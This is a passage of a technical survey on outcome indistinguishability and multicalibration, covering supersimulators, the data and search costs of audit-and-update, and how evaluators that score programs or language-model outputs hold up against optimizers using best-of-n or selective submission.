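The clique version assumes that, for some constant $\alpha > 0$, nobody can count cliques of size $r$ in substantially fewer than $n^{\alpha r}$ steps, even with a randomised algorithm. Under this assumption, there is a Nature for which no predictor much faster than $n^{\alpha r}$ passes the chain of tests with $\varepsilon = 1/(100r)$. Nature's cases are easy to generate, and for a fixed $r$ its outcomes take only polynomial time to compute. (An analogous assumption about circuits gives a similar bound on the number of gates.)

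The fastest known methods take about $n^{0.79r}$ steps. If no faster method is possible and we treat these formulas as exact, tests about cliques of 30 people in a network of 1,000 take about $10^9$ steps each, while the predictor needs about $10^{71}$ steps.

The assumption is plausible but unproven. If the exponent could grow more slowly than linearly in $r$, the counting version of the exponential time hypothesis would be false. Under this hypothesis, counting the solutions of a logical formula takes time exponential in its number of variables.

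The result shows that the exponent in the predictor's running time sometimes has to grow as $1/\varepsilon$, whereas in the general construction it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a gap remains between the two bounds. Allowing a tolerance could avoid the #P-hardness of exact accuracy, but here the predictor needs a long running time even when the tolerance is fixed.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that assumes only that BPP ≠ PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out who will win a game of Hex from a given position, because the computer can try the possible continuations one at a time and reuse its memory. BPP is the class of problems a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. BPP ≠ PSPACE means that some problem in PSPACE isn't in BPP. Most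 complexity theorists believe this, though nobody has proved it. It is a milder assumption than the one about cliques.

The proof uses a problem that Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan described in 2007. The problem is among the hardest in PSPACE. As with clique counting, one can solve it using answers to slightly easier versions, and one can replace any instance with random ones. The chain now has polynomially many tests, each running in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time predictor passes them all.

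This conclusion holds under weaker conditions than the one about cliques, although it sounds stronger. Nature's outcomes may take exponential time to compute, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ must shrink as the cases get longer, because it is one divided by the number of tests. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a polynomial-size predictor when $\varepsilon$ is fixed at 0.1, and the general construction shows that one exists.

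Dwork and colleagues call these results perhaps the most surprising and potentially disturbing in their paper. In the clique example, if known methods are close to the best possible, a predictor needs nearly as much computation as computing $p^*$ itself. The claim that a fairly simple predictor can serve every bounded user, however complicated Nature is, therefore holds only when users see predictions just for the cases they are given. It doesn't hold in general for an evaluator that anyone can query, such as an online service that scores computer programs.

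### Supersimulators

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, drew a more encouraging conclusion from much the same mathematics, and they developed it further in their paper of April 2026. Take any function $g$ that gives each $d$-bit case a yes or a no, any power $k$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$. Dwork and Tankala show that there is a size $s$, with

$$d \;\le\; s \;\le\; d^{\,k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$$

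and a predictor with at most $s$ gates that fools every test with up to $s^k$ gates. They call this predictor a supersimulator. For $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1/10$, it fools tests of size $s^{100}$, and $s$ lies somewhere between $d$ and about $d^{(10^{300})}$. The value of $s$ depends on $g$, but the upper limit doesn't.

The proof is another version of audit and update. It starts with a small predictor and allows tests as large as the hundredth power of the predictor's size. If no test succeeds, the predictor is a supersimulator. Otherwise, the proof uses a successful test to update the predictor, which becomes roughly as large as that test. It then allows tests as large as the hundredth power of the new size, and repeats. The number of updates is limited as before, so eventually no test in the much larger class succeeds. With at most 25 updates, the exponent of $d$ reaches about $100^{25}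 = 10^{50}$, well below the limit of $10^{300}$.

This argument is almost the same as the one for code access, and Dwork and Tankala say that supersimulators were already implicit in that one. A test that reads a program's code and then runs it is larger than the program. The code-access theorem therefore shows that a predictor can withstand tests larger than itself, in addition to giving a very large bound on the predictor's size.

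### Choosing the size after Nature

Supersimulators seem to contradict the counting argument, in which tests with more gates than the predictor always won. The difference is in the order of the choices:

- It is false that, for every size $s$ and every $g$, some predictor of size $s$ fools all tests of size $s^k$.
- It is true that, for every $g$, there is a size $s$ below a fixed limit at which some predictor of size $s$ fools all tests of size $s^k$.

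In the counting argument, we fix the predictor's size and then choose a Nature that is slightly too complicated for it. In the example, the predictor had a million gates and Nature's function needed on the order of 100 million. If we instead fix that Nature first, we can choose an $s$ large enough for the predictor to compute the function exactly, and then no test of any size will find a fault.

The example of the two halves shows how good and bad sizes can alternate. Suppose that a circuit with $10^8$ gates can separate the halves, and that no smaller circuit can do better than chance. Let $k = 2$, so that a predictor of size $s$ must withstand tests of size $s^2$. A predictor that always gives 1/2 needs no more than 100 gates, and it withstands tests of 10,000 gates. A predictor slightly larger than $10^8$ gates can be right about every case, so it withstands every test. But between about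 10,000 and $10^8$ gates, every predictor fails, because the tests can separate the halves and the predictor can't. For any given size, there is a Nature that makes it bad, but no single Nature makes every size below the limit bad.

Both 2009 arguments depend on choosing Nature to suit the predictor's size. The bound by Chen, Chung and Liao also doesn't apply, but for a different reason. It covers simulators built by running tests from the class they have to fool, whereas a supersimulator's construction uses tests from earlier rounds, when the class was much smaller.

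The hardness results for oracle access remain true, because a supersimulator can be large. In the clique example, the supersimulator can have enough gates to count the cliques. In the PSPACE example, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $d$ grows, so the upper limit on $s$ is no longer polynomial in $d$.

### Tests that contain the predictor

A predictor that fools tests sufficiently larger than itself also has several other guarantees. A test with enough gates can include a copy of the predictor, compute its prediction and use that to check calibration. Dwork and Tankala point out that a predictor that fools these tests is therefore approximately calibrated once its predictions are rounded. If it also fools slightly larger tests, it is multicalibrated. Tests more than $q$ times as large as the predictor can include $q$ copies of it, which is as good as allowing them $q$ queries.

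How much the predictor grows depends on how much larger the tests are. If the tests are ten times the size of the predictor, each update multiplies the predictor's size by about 21, just as it did for tests with ten queries. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the predictor could still grow to about $10^{33}$ times its starting size. At $\varepsilon = 1/4$, there are at most four updates, so it grows by a factor of at most about 200,000. The very large figures therefore come partly from requiring tests of size $s^{100}$ and partly from the small tolerance.

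Some applications don't need the evaluator's size to be fixed in advance. Dwork and Tankala study circuits that examine a small labelled sample and decide whether the underlying function has some property. To show which properties a small circuit can test, they replace the circuit with a simpler one, which must fool functions slightly more complex than itself. The ordinary regularity lemma can't provide such a replacement, but a supersimulator can. The proof only needs a suitable size to exist below a known limit.

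### An evaluator against a stronger optimizer

Supersimulators show that an optimizer with polynomially more computing power than an evaluator cannot always tell the evaluator's predictions from reality. For every Nature whose outcomes are fixed, there is an evaluator of some size $s$ whose predictions no test of size $s^{100}$ can distinguish from reality with an advantage above 0.1.

This is of limited help to a developer who has to choose the size beforehand. Suppose the developer can build an evaluator with at most $10^{12}$ gates and expects an optimizer with $10^{15}$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any evaluator of that size or smaller can withstand the optimizer, because $10^{12}$ may be a bad size for the Nature in question. The next good size may be too large to build, since for 100-bit cases the upper limit on $s$ has about $2 \times 10^{300}$ digits.

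A good size can also be too small to protect against the optimizer. In the example of the two halves, the evaluator that always gives 1/2 counts as a supersimulator because it withstands tests of 10,000 gates. But an optimizer with $10^{15}$ gates can easily separate the halves, so this evaluator gives no protection against it. The developer could rule out such evaluators by requiring that the tests always include everything the optimizer can compute. But the construction might then produce an evaluator larger than the optimizer, which the developer wanted to avoid.

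Like the bound for sample access, the theorem proves only that the evaluator exists. Here the search in each round would cover all circuits with up to $s^k$ gates. Checking that a given evaluator is a supersimulator would mean ruling out all of them, and most are far larger than anything the developer could run.

Like every OI guarantee, this one is an average over Nature's cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an evaluator could assign probability 1 to a tenth of all cases even though each case in that tenth is certain to fail.

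## How much data and search a larger class of tests needs

Even when a good predictor exists, finding it requires recorded cases to learn from and computing time to search for tests that the current predictor fails. Both requirements grow with the class of tests, but at very different rates.

Suppose a program's description consists of 100 yes-or-no attributes. Fixing the values of any four attributes defines about 63 million groups, which a computer can check one by one. Circuits with 1,000 gates can define up to about $2^{22{,}000}$ groups, too many for any computer to check that way. The data requirement grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from the four-attribute groups to the circuits multiplies it by only about 850.

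### Finding a failed test

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that the search in each round of audit and update amounts to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a class of rules that assign $+1$ or $-1$ to every case, and suppose each case $i$ also has a label $y_i$ between $-1$ and $1$. The correlation of a rule $c$ with the labels is the average of $c(i)\,y_i$. Given two thresholds $\rho \ge \tau > 0$, a weak agnostic learner must return a function $h$, not necessarily in $\mathcal{C}$, with a correlation above $\tau$ whenever some rule in $\mathcal{C}$ has a correlation above $\rho$. It is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels well, and "weak" because $h$ may be much worse than the best rule.

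A developer with such a learner can use it to build a multicalibrated predictor:

1. Correct the predictor's overall calibration. Then take the cases with predictions near some value $v$, label each with half its error, $(v - y^*)/2$, and label all other cases 0.
2. If the predictor is wrong on a large enough slice of some group $S$, the rule that gives $+1$ inside $S$ and $-1$ outside correlates with these labels or with their negatives.
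3. Run the learner, which returns some $h$ that also correlates with them.
4. Change the prediction on those cases from $v$ to $v - \eta h(i)$, where $\eta$ is a small step.

Each change brings the predictor closer to $p^*$, which limits the number of rounds as before. In the example of 1,000 programs, the evaluator that gives 0.6 to every program is calibrated overall. Correct programs get the label $-0.2$ and faulty ones get $0.3$. The rule that gives $+1$ to long programs and $-1$ to short ones has a correlation of 0.1 with these labels.

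Real errors may be much harder to detect. With a tolerance of 0.1, predictions in steps of 0.1, and a smallest group containing 10% of cases, the theorem requires a learner that works when the best rule's correlation is only 0.00005.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that any fast method of multicalibration for $\mathcal{C}$ gives a fast weak agnostic learner, whether or not the method works by looking for failed tests. The learner treats any given set of labels as outcomes, runs the method, and returns $+1$ where the prediction is positive and $-1$ where it is negative. If some rule in $\mathcal{C}$ correlates with the labels, the predictions have to reflect this within the rule's group, so their signs correlate with the labels too. (If the group is tiny or the labels lean heavily one way, a constant answer is good enough.)

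### Classes that are hard to search

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, multicalibration can take time of order $|\mathcal{C}|^t$ for some constant $t > 0$, so no general method can run in time that grows like the logarithm of $|\mathcal{C}|$.

The class of small circuits is the clearest example of a class that is hard to search, assuming one-way functions exist. That assumption implies that pseudorandom functions exist. A small circuit containing the secret key can compute such a function, but no efficient observer without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. Suppose Nature's outcomes follow one of these functions and a predictor gives every case 1/2. The test that checks whether the outcome matches the function with this key belongs to the class and has an advantage of 1/2. But an auditor who could efficiently find this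 test, or anything noticeably correlated with it, would have broken the function's pseudorandomness.

Some much simpler classes also seem intractable. One consists of parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of the bits in some chosen set are 1. When outcomes follow such a rule with some random errors, the best known general methods take nearly exponential time to find it, and cryptographers rely on that difficulty. Another consists of halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of attributes with a threshold. Stefan Tiegel (2023) proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even when some halfspace is right on almost every case.

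In practice, a developer can run a standard learning program on the predictor's errors to look for failed tests, and stop when it finds none. Anyone can confirm a reported failure on fresh data, but the class may still contain a failed test when the program finds none.

An optimizer that runs the auditor's search on the same data won't find a failed test if the auditor didn't, so the developer may not need the full guarantee against that optimizer. But an optimizer may search better than the auditor or know something the auditor doesn't, such as the key to the pseudorandom function. How reliable the evaluator is against such an optimizer depends on whose search is better, and the size of the class doesn't determine that.

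### Data and the size of the class

Estimating one test's acceptance rate to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ recorded cases. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the sample needed grows slowly with the number of tests. By a standard bound, about 1,050 cases are enough to give a 90% chance that the estimated rates of 63 million tests are all within 0.1 of the true rates.

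Audit and update chooses each new test after looking at the data, so it may build accidents of the sample into the predictor. Drawing a fresh sample for each update avoids this but uses more data. Dwork and colleagues' bound for OI is of order $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring smaller factors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample and add carefully chosen noise to the answers the algorithm gets from it. This technique, from research on privacy, keeps the algorithm from depending too much on any single case. With a tolerance of 0.1 and groups of at least 10% of all cases, it lowers their bound from about $10^{12}$ cases to $10^7$, each multiplied by the logarithm of the number of groups.

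The number of tests is a poor measure when the class is infinite, as it is when there is a test "longer than $L$" for every number $L$. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* replaces the logarithm of this number with the fat-shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the tests can split in every possible way, with a clear margin between their responses to the two parts. For the length tests it is 1, because no such test picks out the shorter of two programs and leaves out the longer. Without assumptions about Nature, the number of recorded cases needed for OI is at least about an eighth of this dimension and at most the dimension times a factor of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithms.

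By the lower bound, a developer who expects an optimizer with $10^{15}$ gates needs more than a trillion recorded outcomes in the worst case for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even with unlimited time to search. A circuit can recognise one stored 100-bit case with about 100 gates, so circuits with $10^{15}$ gates can pick out any subset of a set of $10^{13}$ stored cases, and the dimension is at least $10^{13}$.

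### Using what is known about Nature

A learner who knows something about Nature may need far less data. *Metric Entropy Duality* studies learners who know how often each case occurs and that $p^*$ belongs to some set $\mathcal{P}$ of predictors. Suppose every predictor in $\mathcal{P}$ gives 0 to programs that don't compile and can give any value to the rest. If the tests involve only programs that don't compile, the learner needs no data. If the tests can check the other programs in every possible way, the learner must learn $p^*$ on those programs to pass. The two classes of tests could be equally large and complicated, so the amount of data needed depends on how the tests relate to the possible predictors.

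The right measure is metric entropy. Call two predictors close if no test in the class $\mathcal{A}$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ between them, and let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of predictors such that everything in $\mathcal{P}$ is close to one of them. The metric entropy is $\log_2 N(\varepsilon)$. For a 90% chance of success, the number of samples $n$ satisfies

$$\log_2 N(2\varepsilon) - 0.2 \;\le\; n \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\log N(\varepsilon/32) + 1}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

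The proof of the lower bound starts with the largest possible set of predictors in $\mathcal{P}$ such that some test separates each pair by more than $2\varepsilon$. This set has at least $N(2\varepsilon)$ members, and no single answer can be within $\varepsilon$ of two of them. Once the sampled cases are fixed, $n$ yes-or-no outcomes can form only $2^n$ patterns, so a learner can give at most $2^n$ answers. It can therefore be right about nearly all of these predictors only if $2^n$ is nearly as large as their number.

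Counting tests instead of predictors gives a similar result, if two tests are treated as nearly the same when they respond alike to every predictor in $\mathcal{P}$. The paper proves that the two counts determine each other up to factors that depend on $\varepsilon$. This is related to a conjecture in geometry that Albrecht Pietsch proposed in 1972.

These bounds assume that $p^*$ is in $\mathcal{P}$. Without this assumption, if the learner has to do nearly as well as the best predictor in $\mathcal{P}$, removing tests can increase the amount of data needed. The best predictor may do much better on the shorter list of tests, so the learner has to meet a higher standard.

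### Data and the size of the error

Until 2026, nobody knew how the data requirement for multicalibration depends on the allowed error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles this up to logarithmic factors. It measures error by adding up the errors of all the slices in a group, each multiplied by the slice's share of all cases, and taking the worst group:

$$\max_{S \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_v \Pr[i \in S,\ p(i) = v] \cdot \big|\,E[y^* \mid i \in S,\ p(i) = v] - v\,\big|$$

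Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples if the number of groups may grow as any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. Calibration alone takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, because a learner can estimate the overall rate of yes outcomes and predict that rate for every case.

Multicalibration also needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples if the number of groups stays fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $g$ groups, there are at most $2^g$ combinations of memberships, and the learner can estimate the rate for each one. But $2^g$ grows so quickly that, ignoring constants, this method needs fewer than $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ only with six groups or fewer. The paper proves that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are unavoidable even if the number of groups grows only as a suitable power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

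The proof uses about $1/\varepsilon$ types of case, arranged in a line. The probability of a yes rises along the line in steps, each with an unknown shift of order $\varepsilon$. Because the probabilities rise, any fixed prediction is too high before some point on the line and too low after it. A small collection of groups can represent all such dividing points well enough to reveal errors on either side. A predictor that is multicalibrated on these groups must therefore be close to $p^*$ and get most of the shifts right. Detecting a shift of size $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples of that type, so all the types together need about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10 types with 100 samples each.

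To show that $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are enough, the paper runs an online algorithm on the data and averages the rules the algorithm used along the way. The resulting predictor is randomized, but the lower bound also covers randomized predictors. Measured in the same way, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about $10^{14}$ samples, compared with $10^6$ for the newer method.

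Predicting several related quantities requires more data. A hospital might want to predict the mean length of a patient's stay, its variance, and its skewness, which shows whether a few patients stay much longer than the rest. As with the variances discussed earlier, each quantity after the first makes sense only among patients with the same predictions for the quantities before it. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove that, under some regularity conditions, $k \ge 2$ quantities linked in this way require about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ samples. There are about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ combinations of predictions to distinguish, and each needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples.

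Ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Task | Rate | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration of a probability | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration of mean and mean absolute deviation | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Multicalibration of mean, variance and skewness | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

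These figures apply to moderate numbers of groups. If the groups are all $2^{22{,}000}$ circuits with 1,000 gates, the logarithm of their number multiplies the upper bound for multicalibration of a probability by about 15,000, which gives 15 million samples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That much data is expensive for a developer who has to pay people to check programs, but collecting it is feasible, while searching all the circuits isn't.

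### When cases arrive one at a time

The same rate appears in sequential forecasting. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that over $T$ rounds, no forecaster can guarantee a total error, again summed over the slices, that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. An error of $T^{2/3}$ averages 0.1 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Existing algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors. For calibration alone, a forecaster can do slightly better than $T^{2/3}$, but nobody knows the best possible rate.

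Three groups are enough to prove the bound if membership may depend on the prediction. In the proof, the forecaster can tell the true probability $p^*$ of each case from the case itself. One group contains the rounds in which the forecast is well above $p^*$, another those in which it is well below, and the third those in which it is close.

Suppose that $T$ is a million and that the cases cycle through 100 different probabilities. Each probability occurs 10,000 times, and by chance its number of yes outcomes differs from the expected number by something like 100. A forecaster who always announces the true probability therefore has a total error of about $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$, which is $T^{2/3}$. When only calibration matters, the forecaster can sometimes lower this error by announcing something other than the true probability, so that new errors cancel old ones. With the three groups,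 large departures from the true probability add error in the first two, and small departures can't cancel enough of the noise in the third, so even perfect knowledge of Nature doesn't remove this error.

If group membership can depend only on the case, calibrating on a fixed number of groups is at most a constant factor harder than ordinary calibration, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of memberships. The paper proves the $T^{2/3}$ bound, up to logarithmic factors, for a collection of about $(\log T)^3$ such groups. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate in *Defensive Generation* is consistent with this because it bounds the error on each test separately and grows with the test's norm, while the $T^{2/3}$ bound is for the sum of absolute errors over all predicted values.

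### Tests that see many cases

Dwork and colleagues' replacement argument shows that seeing $k$ cases instead of one multiplies a test's advantage by at most $k$. How much the advantage actually grows depends on the kind of error.

Suppose an evaluator predicts that a certain type of program never fails, when in fact 1% of them do. A single failure disproves the prediction, so a few hundred programs will almost certainly expose the error. If the evaluator instead predicts that half of them fail, when 51% do, detecting the error reliably takes tens of thousands of programs. The advantage on one program is 0.01 in both examples.

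The squared Hellinger distance captures this difference. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$H^2(P, Q) = 1 - \sum_z \sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}$$

Someone with unlimited computing power needs about $1/H^2$ samples to tell the two apart reliably. That is about 200 in the first example and 20,000 in the second.

Observers with limited computing power may need many more samples than unbounded observers, because they can't detect every difference between the distributions. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2025) work out how many in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*. They build a multicalibrated predictor that predicts which of the two distributions a sample came from. Small circuits can't tell the distributions apart among samples with the same prediction, so the distributions can be made identical there without a change that small circuits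 can detect. This gives two substitute distributions, $\tilde{P}$ and $\tilde{Q}$, that differ only in ways small circuits can use. An efficient observer then needs about $1/H^2(\tilde{P}, \tilde{Q})$ samples.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of error an evaluator makes has to assume the factor of $k$. Keeping the advantage below 0.1 on 1,000 programs then requires an error of at most 0.0001 on each. At the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate, this takes about $10^{12}$ samples, compared with about 1,000 for an error of 0.1.

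### A class of tests that never stops growing

Unlike the classes so far, the class of tests in Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction has no limit on its size. The probabilities are prices for shares that pay one dollar if a statement is true, and the tests are all the betting strategies, or traders, that run in polynomial time. Each day, a program publishes more proofs and the traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the prices if, across all the ways the statements could still turn out, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit.

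On day $n$, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Add the $n$th trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. Make a copy of each trader with a budget of one dollar, another with two dollars, and so on, and scale back any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, in which trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$.
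4. Find prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because trades have to vary continuously with prices, as in defensive forecasting.

The large trader can gain at most one dollar, because the daily limits add up to one. The weighted budgets add up to two dollars, so the other copies can't lose more than that. No copy's weighted gain can therefore exceed three dollars, so no trader can exploit the prices.

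If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches one dollar as $n$ grows, even if its proof won't appear until much later.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Step 2 considers the possible combinations of true and false statements, and 1,000 statements can have up to $2^{1000}$ combinations. Step 4 finds the prices by brute force. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. The fiftieth trader, with a budget of one dollar, has weight $2^{-51}$, so the argument limits its winnings only to about seven quadrillion dollars. An optimizer that far down the list could do well for a very long time before the prices corrected for it.

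## What happens when an optimizer chooses the cases

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) limits an evaluator's average error only over the cases that Nature produces. When an optimizer chooses the cases, the error can be much larger, depending on how rarely Nature produces such cases and whether any test in the class can pick them out.

Suppose the optimizer submits only cases from some set $S$, in the proportions in which Nature produces them, and let $m$ be the probability of $S$ under Nature's distribution. As shown earlier, the distinguisher "in $S$ and yes" has an advantage of $m$ times the evaluator's average error on $S$. If this distinguisher is in the class, then

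$$\big|\,E[p(i) \mid i \in S] - E[p^*(i) \mid i \in S]\,\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.02 if $S$ contains half of all cases and at most 0.2 if it contains one case in 20. The bound doesn't rule out any error for sets that contain 1% of cases or fewer, like the small groups discussed earlier. If the distinguisher isn't in the class, there is no bound for any $m$.

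An optimizer can also favour some cases without excluding the rest. Let $w(i)$ be the frequency of case $i$ among the submissions divided by its frequency in Nature, and let $W$ be the largest value of $w$. A distinguisher that accepts yes outcomes with probability $w(i)/W$ has an advantage of $1/W$ times the average error on the submissions. If the class contains this distinguisher, that error is at most $W\varepsilon$. (If the optimizer submits only cases from $S$, $W = 1/m$.) If the optimizer invents cases that Nature never produces, no finite $W$ exists and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

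### Picking the highest score

The simplest optimizer draws $n$ candidates independently from Nature's distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers often use this method, called best-of-$n$, to choose among a language model's answers. If the evaluator is exactly calibrated, the winning score is not too high on average. The choice depends only on the $n$ scores, and because the draws are independent, the other candidates' scores give no information about whether the winner will succeed. A winner with a score of $v$ therefore succeeds with probability $v$, like any other candidate with that score.

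In the running example, suppose the optimizer uses the evaluator that gives 0.4 to long programs and 0.8 to short ones, and keeps the highest-scoring of five programs, breaking ties at random. At least one of the five is short in 31 of 32 draws, so the average winning score is about 0.79. The winner is also correct about 79% of the time, compared with 60% for a program picked at random.

This may seem to contradict a well-known result in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe how people who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, because its estimate was often too high by chance. This happens when the estimates are raw measurements. They show that Bayesian estimates, which pull each measurement towards what one would have expected without it, can correct the bias.

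*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the bias when a developer measures $K$ proposed changes to an AI system and keeps the best. If the developer uses fresh test data, the measured gain of the winner exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. For ten changes, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.54. If $\sigma$ is two percentage points and half the variance is noise, the winner looks about 1.5 points better than it is. Multiplying each change's measured distance from the average by $h^2$ removes the bias, and this is what calibrating the scores would do.

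### Rare top scores

Approximate calibration gives much weaker protection under best-of-$n$. Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 1 to 1% of cases that all fail, and is right about every other case. The distinguisher "scored 1 and correct" has an advantage of only 0.01. But an optimizer that takes the best of $n$ candidates will find at least one of these cases 63% of the time when $n = 100$, and more than 99% of the time when $n = 500$. This is consistent with the general bound. Best-of-$n$ can make a case at most $n$ times more common, so $W$ is at most $n$ and the error can be as large as $n\varepsilon$.

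Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse when drawing more candidates makes the result worse. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of candidates whose score is at quantile $u$, so that $Q(0.99)$ is the quality of candidates that outscore 99% of the others. The average quality of the winner is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves towards $u = 1$. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from roughly the top 1% about half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere. Under exact calibration, a higher score means a higher success rate, so $Q$ never falls and extra candidates can't lower $V$.

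A fault in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores stays almost invisible until the number of candidates $n$ reaches about $1/\delta$. So a developer who has seen quality improve up to 100 candidates can't conclude that it will keep improving up to 10,000.

Whether $Q$ eventually falls depends on the kind of errors that produce extreme scores. Gui and colleagues consider scores that equal the true quality plus an independent error. Because quality has an upper limit, an extremely high score must come mostly from a large error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a slightly larger error is far less likely at the extremes, so the highest scores still indicate the best candidates. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning very large errors are only a little rarer than large ones, an extreme score carries almost no information about quality, and the winner is eventually no better than a candidate picked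 at random. The winner can be worse than random, even with bell-curve errors, if the errors vary most for bad candidates, because those candidates then produce most of the extreme scores. Calibrating the scores would also fix the ranking, since extreme raw scores that carry no information would get an average score and stop winning.

### Choosing with knowledge that the evaluator lacks

Best-of-$n$ uses only the scores. Suppose instead that an optimizer can tell which 100 of the 500 short programs are wrong and gains something by submitting them, perhaps because they take less work to write. It submits only those 100. The evaluator gives each one 0.8, and none of them works.

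The evaluator is perfectly calibrated, and its scores are right on average for both long and short programs. The failure does not necessarily violate an OI guarantee either. The 100 programs are a tenth of all cases, so the distinguisher "one of these programs and correct" has an advantage of $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the evaluator satisfies the guarantee even if this distinguisher is in the class.

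A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps if the distinguisher is in the class. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average score for these programs can be at most 0.1. But the optimizer may be able to choose a much rarer set. To keep the error below 0.1 on a set that contains one case in a million, the developer needs $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$. At that tolerance, the bound on audit-and-update rounds is 25 trillion. The developer would also need about $10^{21}$ recorded cases at the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate for multicalibration.

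*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports a similar failure in research on decisions such as which patients to treat or which customers to offer a discount. Researchers often fit a model to past data, choose the decisions the model predicts will work best, and then use a model again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers with such estimates in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on a model in this way.

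Bastani and colleagues construct examples where the predicted benefit of an optimizer's decisions is arbitrarily far above the real one, even though the usual defences hold: the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, and the researchers fitted separate models for choosing decisions and for evaluating them. Statistical methods usually pull predictions towards an average where data is scarce. This causes little error on past decisions, because few of them fall in those regions, but an optimizer may move many decisions there. For example, suppose people from some group find work 30% of the time in city A and 10% of the time in city B. Few of them have ever lived in B, so the model pulls its estimate for B up to 40%. A program that assigns people to cities using these estimates will send the whole group to B, for a predicted gain of 10 percentage points and a true loss of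 20. Evaluating the assignments with a second model fitted to different data doesn't help if that model makes the same error.

They also simulated a real use of this method, the assignment of refugees to cities. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than chance, yet the method still produced an estimated gain in employment of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method would produce estimates of that size even if there were no gain, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false.

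If past assignments were random, a safer method is to look only at refugees who happened to go to the city that the new policy would have chosen, and count how many found work. The equivalent for an evaluator of programs is to check a random sample of the programs that the optimizer submits. This measures the error on the submissions directly, whatever the class of tests, but it works only if someone can check the programs.

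### Turning each exploit into a test

If people can check submissions, they will soon notice the 100 wrong programs. If programs with a score of 0.8 succeeded 80% of the time, ten in a row would fail only about once in ten million times. The developer can then add a test for the exploit and correct the evaluator, and do the same when the optimizer finds another exploit.

The squared-error argument behind audit and update suggests that this can't go on forever. Suppose the evaluator overestimates the cases in a set $S$ of probability $m$ by $e$ on average, and the developer lowers its predictions on $S$ by $e$. The mean squared distance to $p^*$ then falls by at least $me^2$. As before, the distance starts at no more than 1/4, so the optimizer can find at most

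$$\frac{1}{4me^2}$$

exploits with an error of at least $e$ on a set of probability at least $m$. If every exploit has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the earlier limit of $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ applies. Nothing in this count depends on how the optimizer finds its exploits, so a cleverer one doesn't get more.

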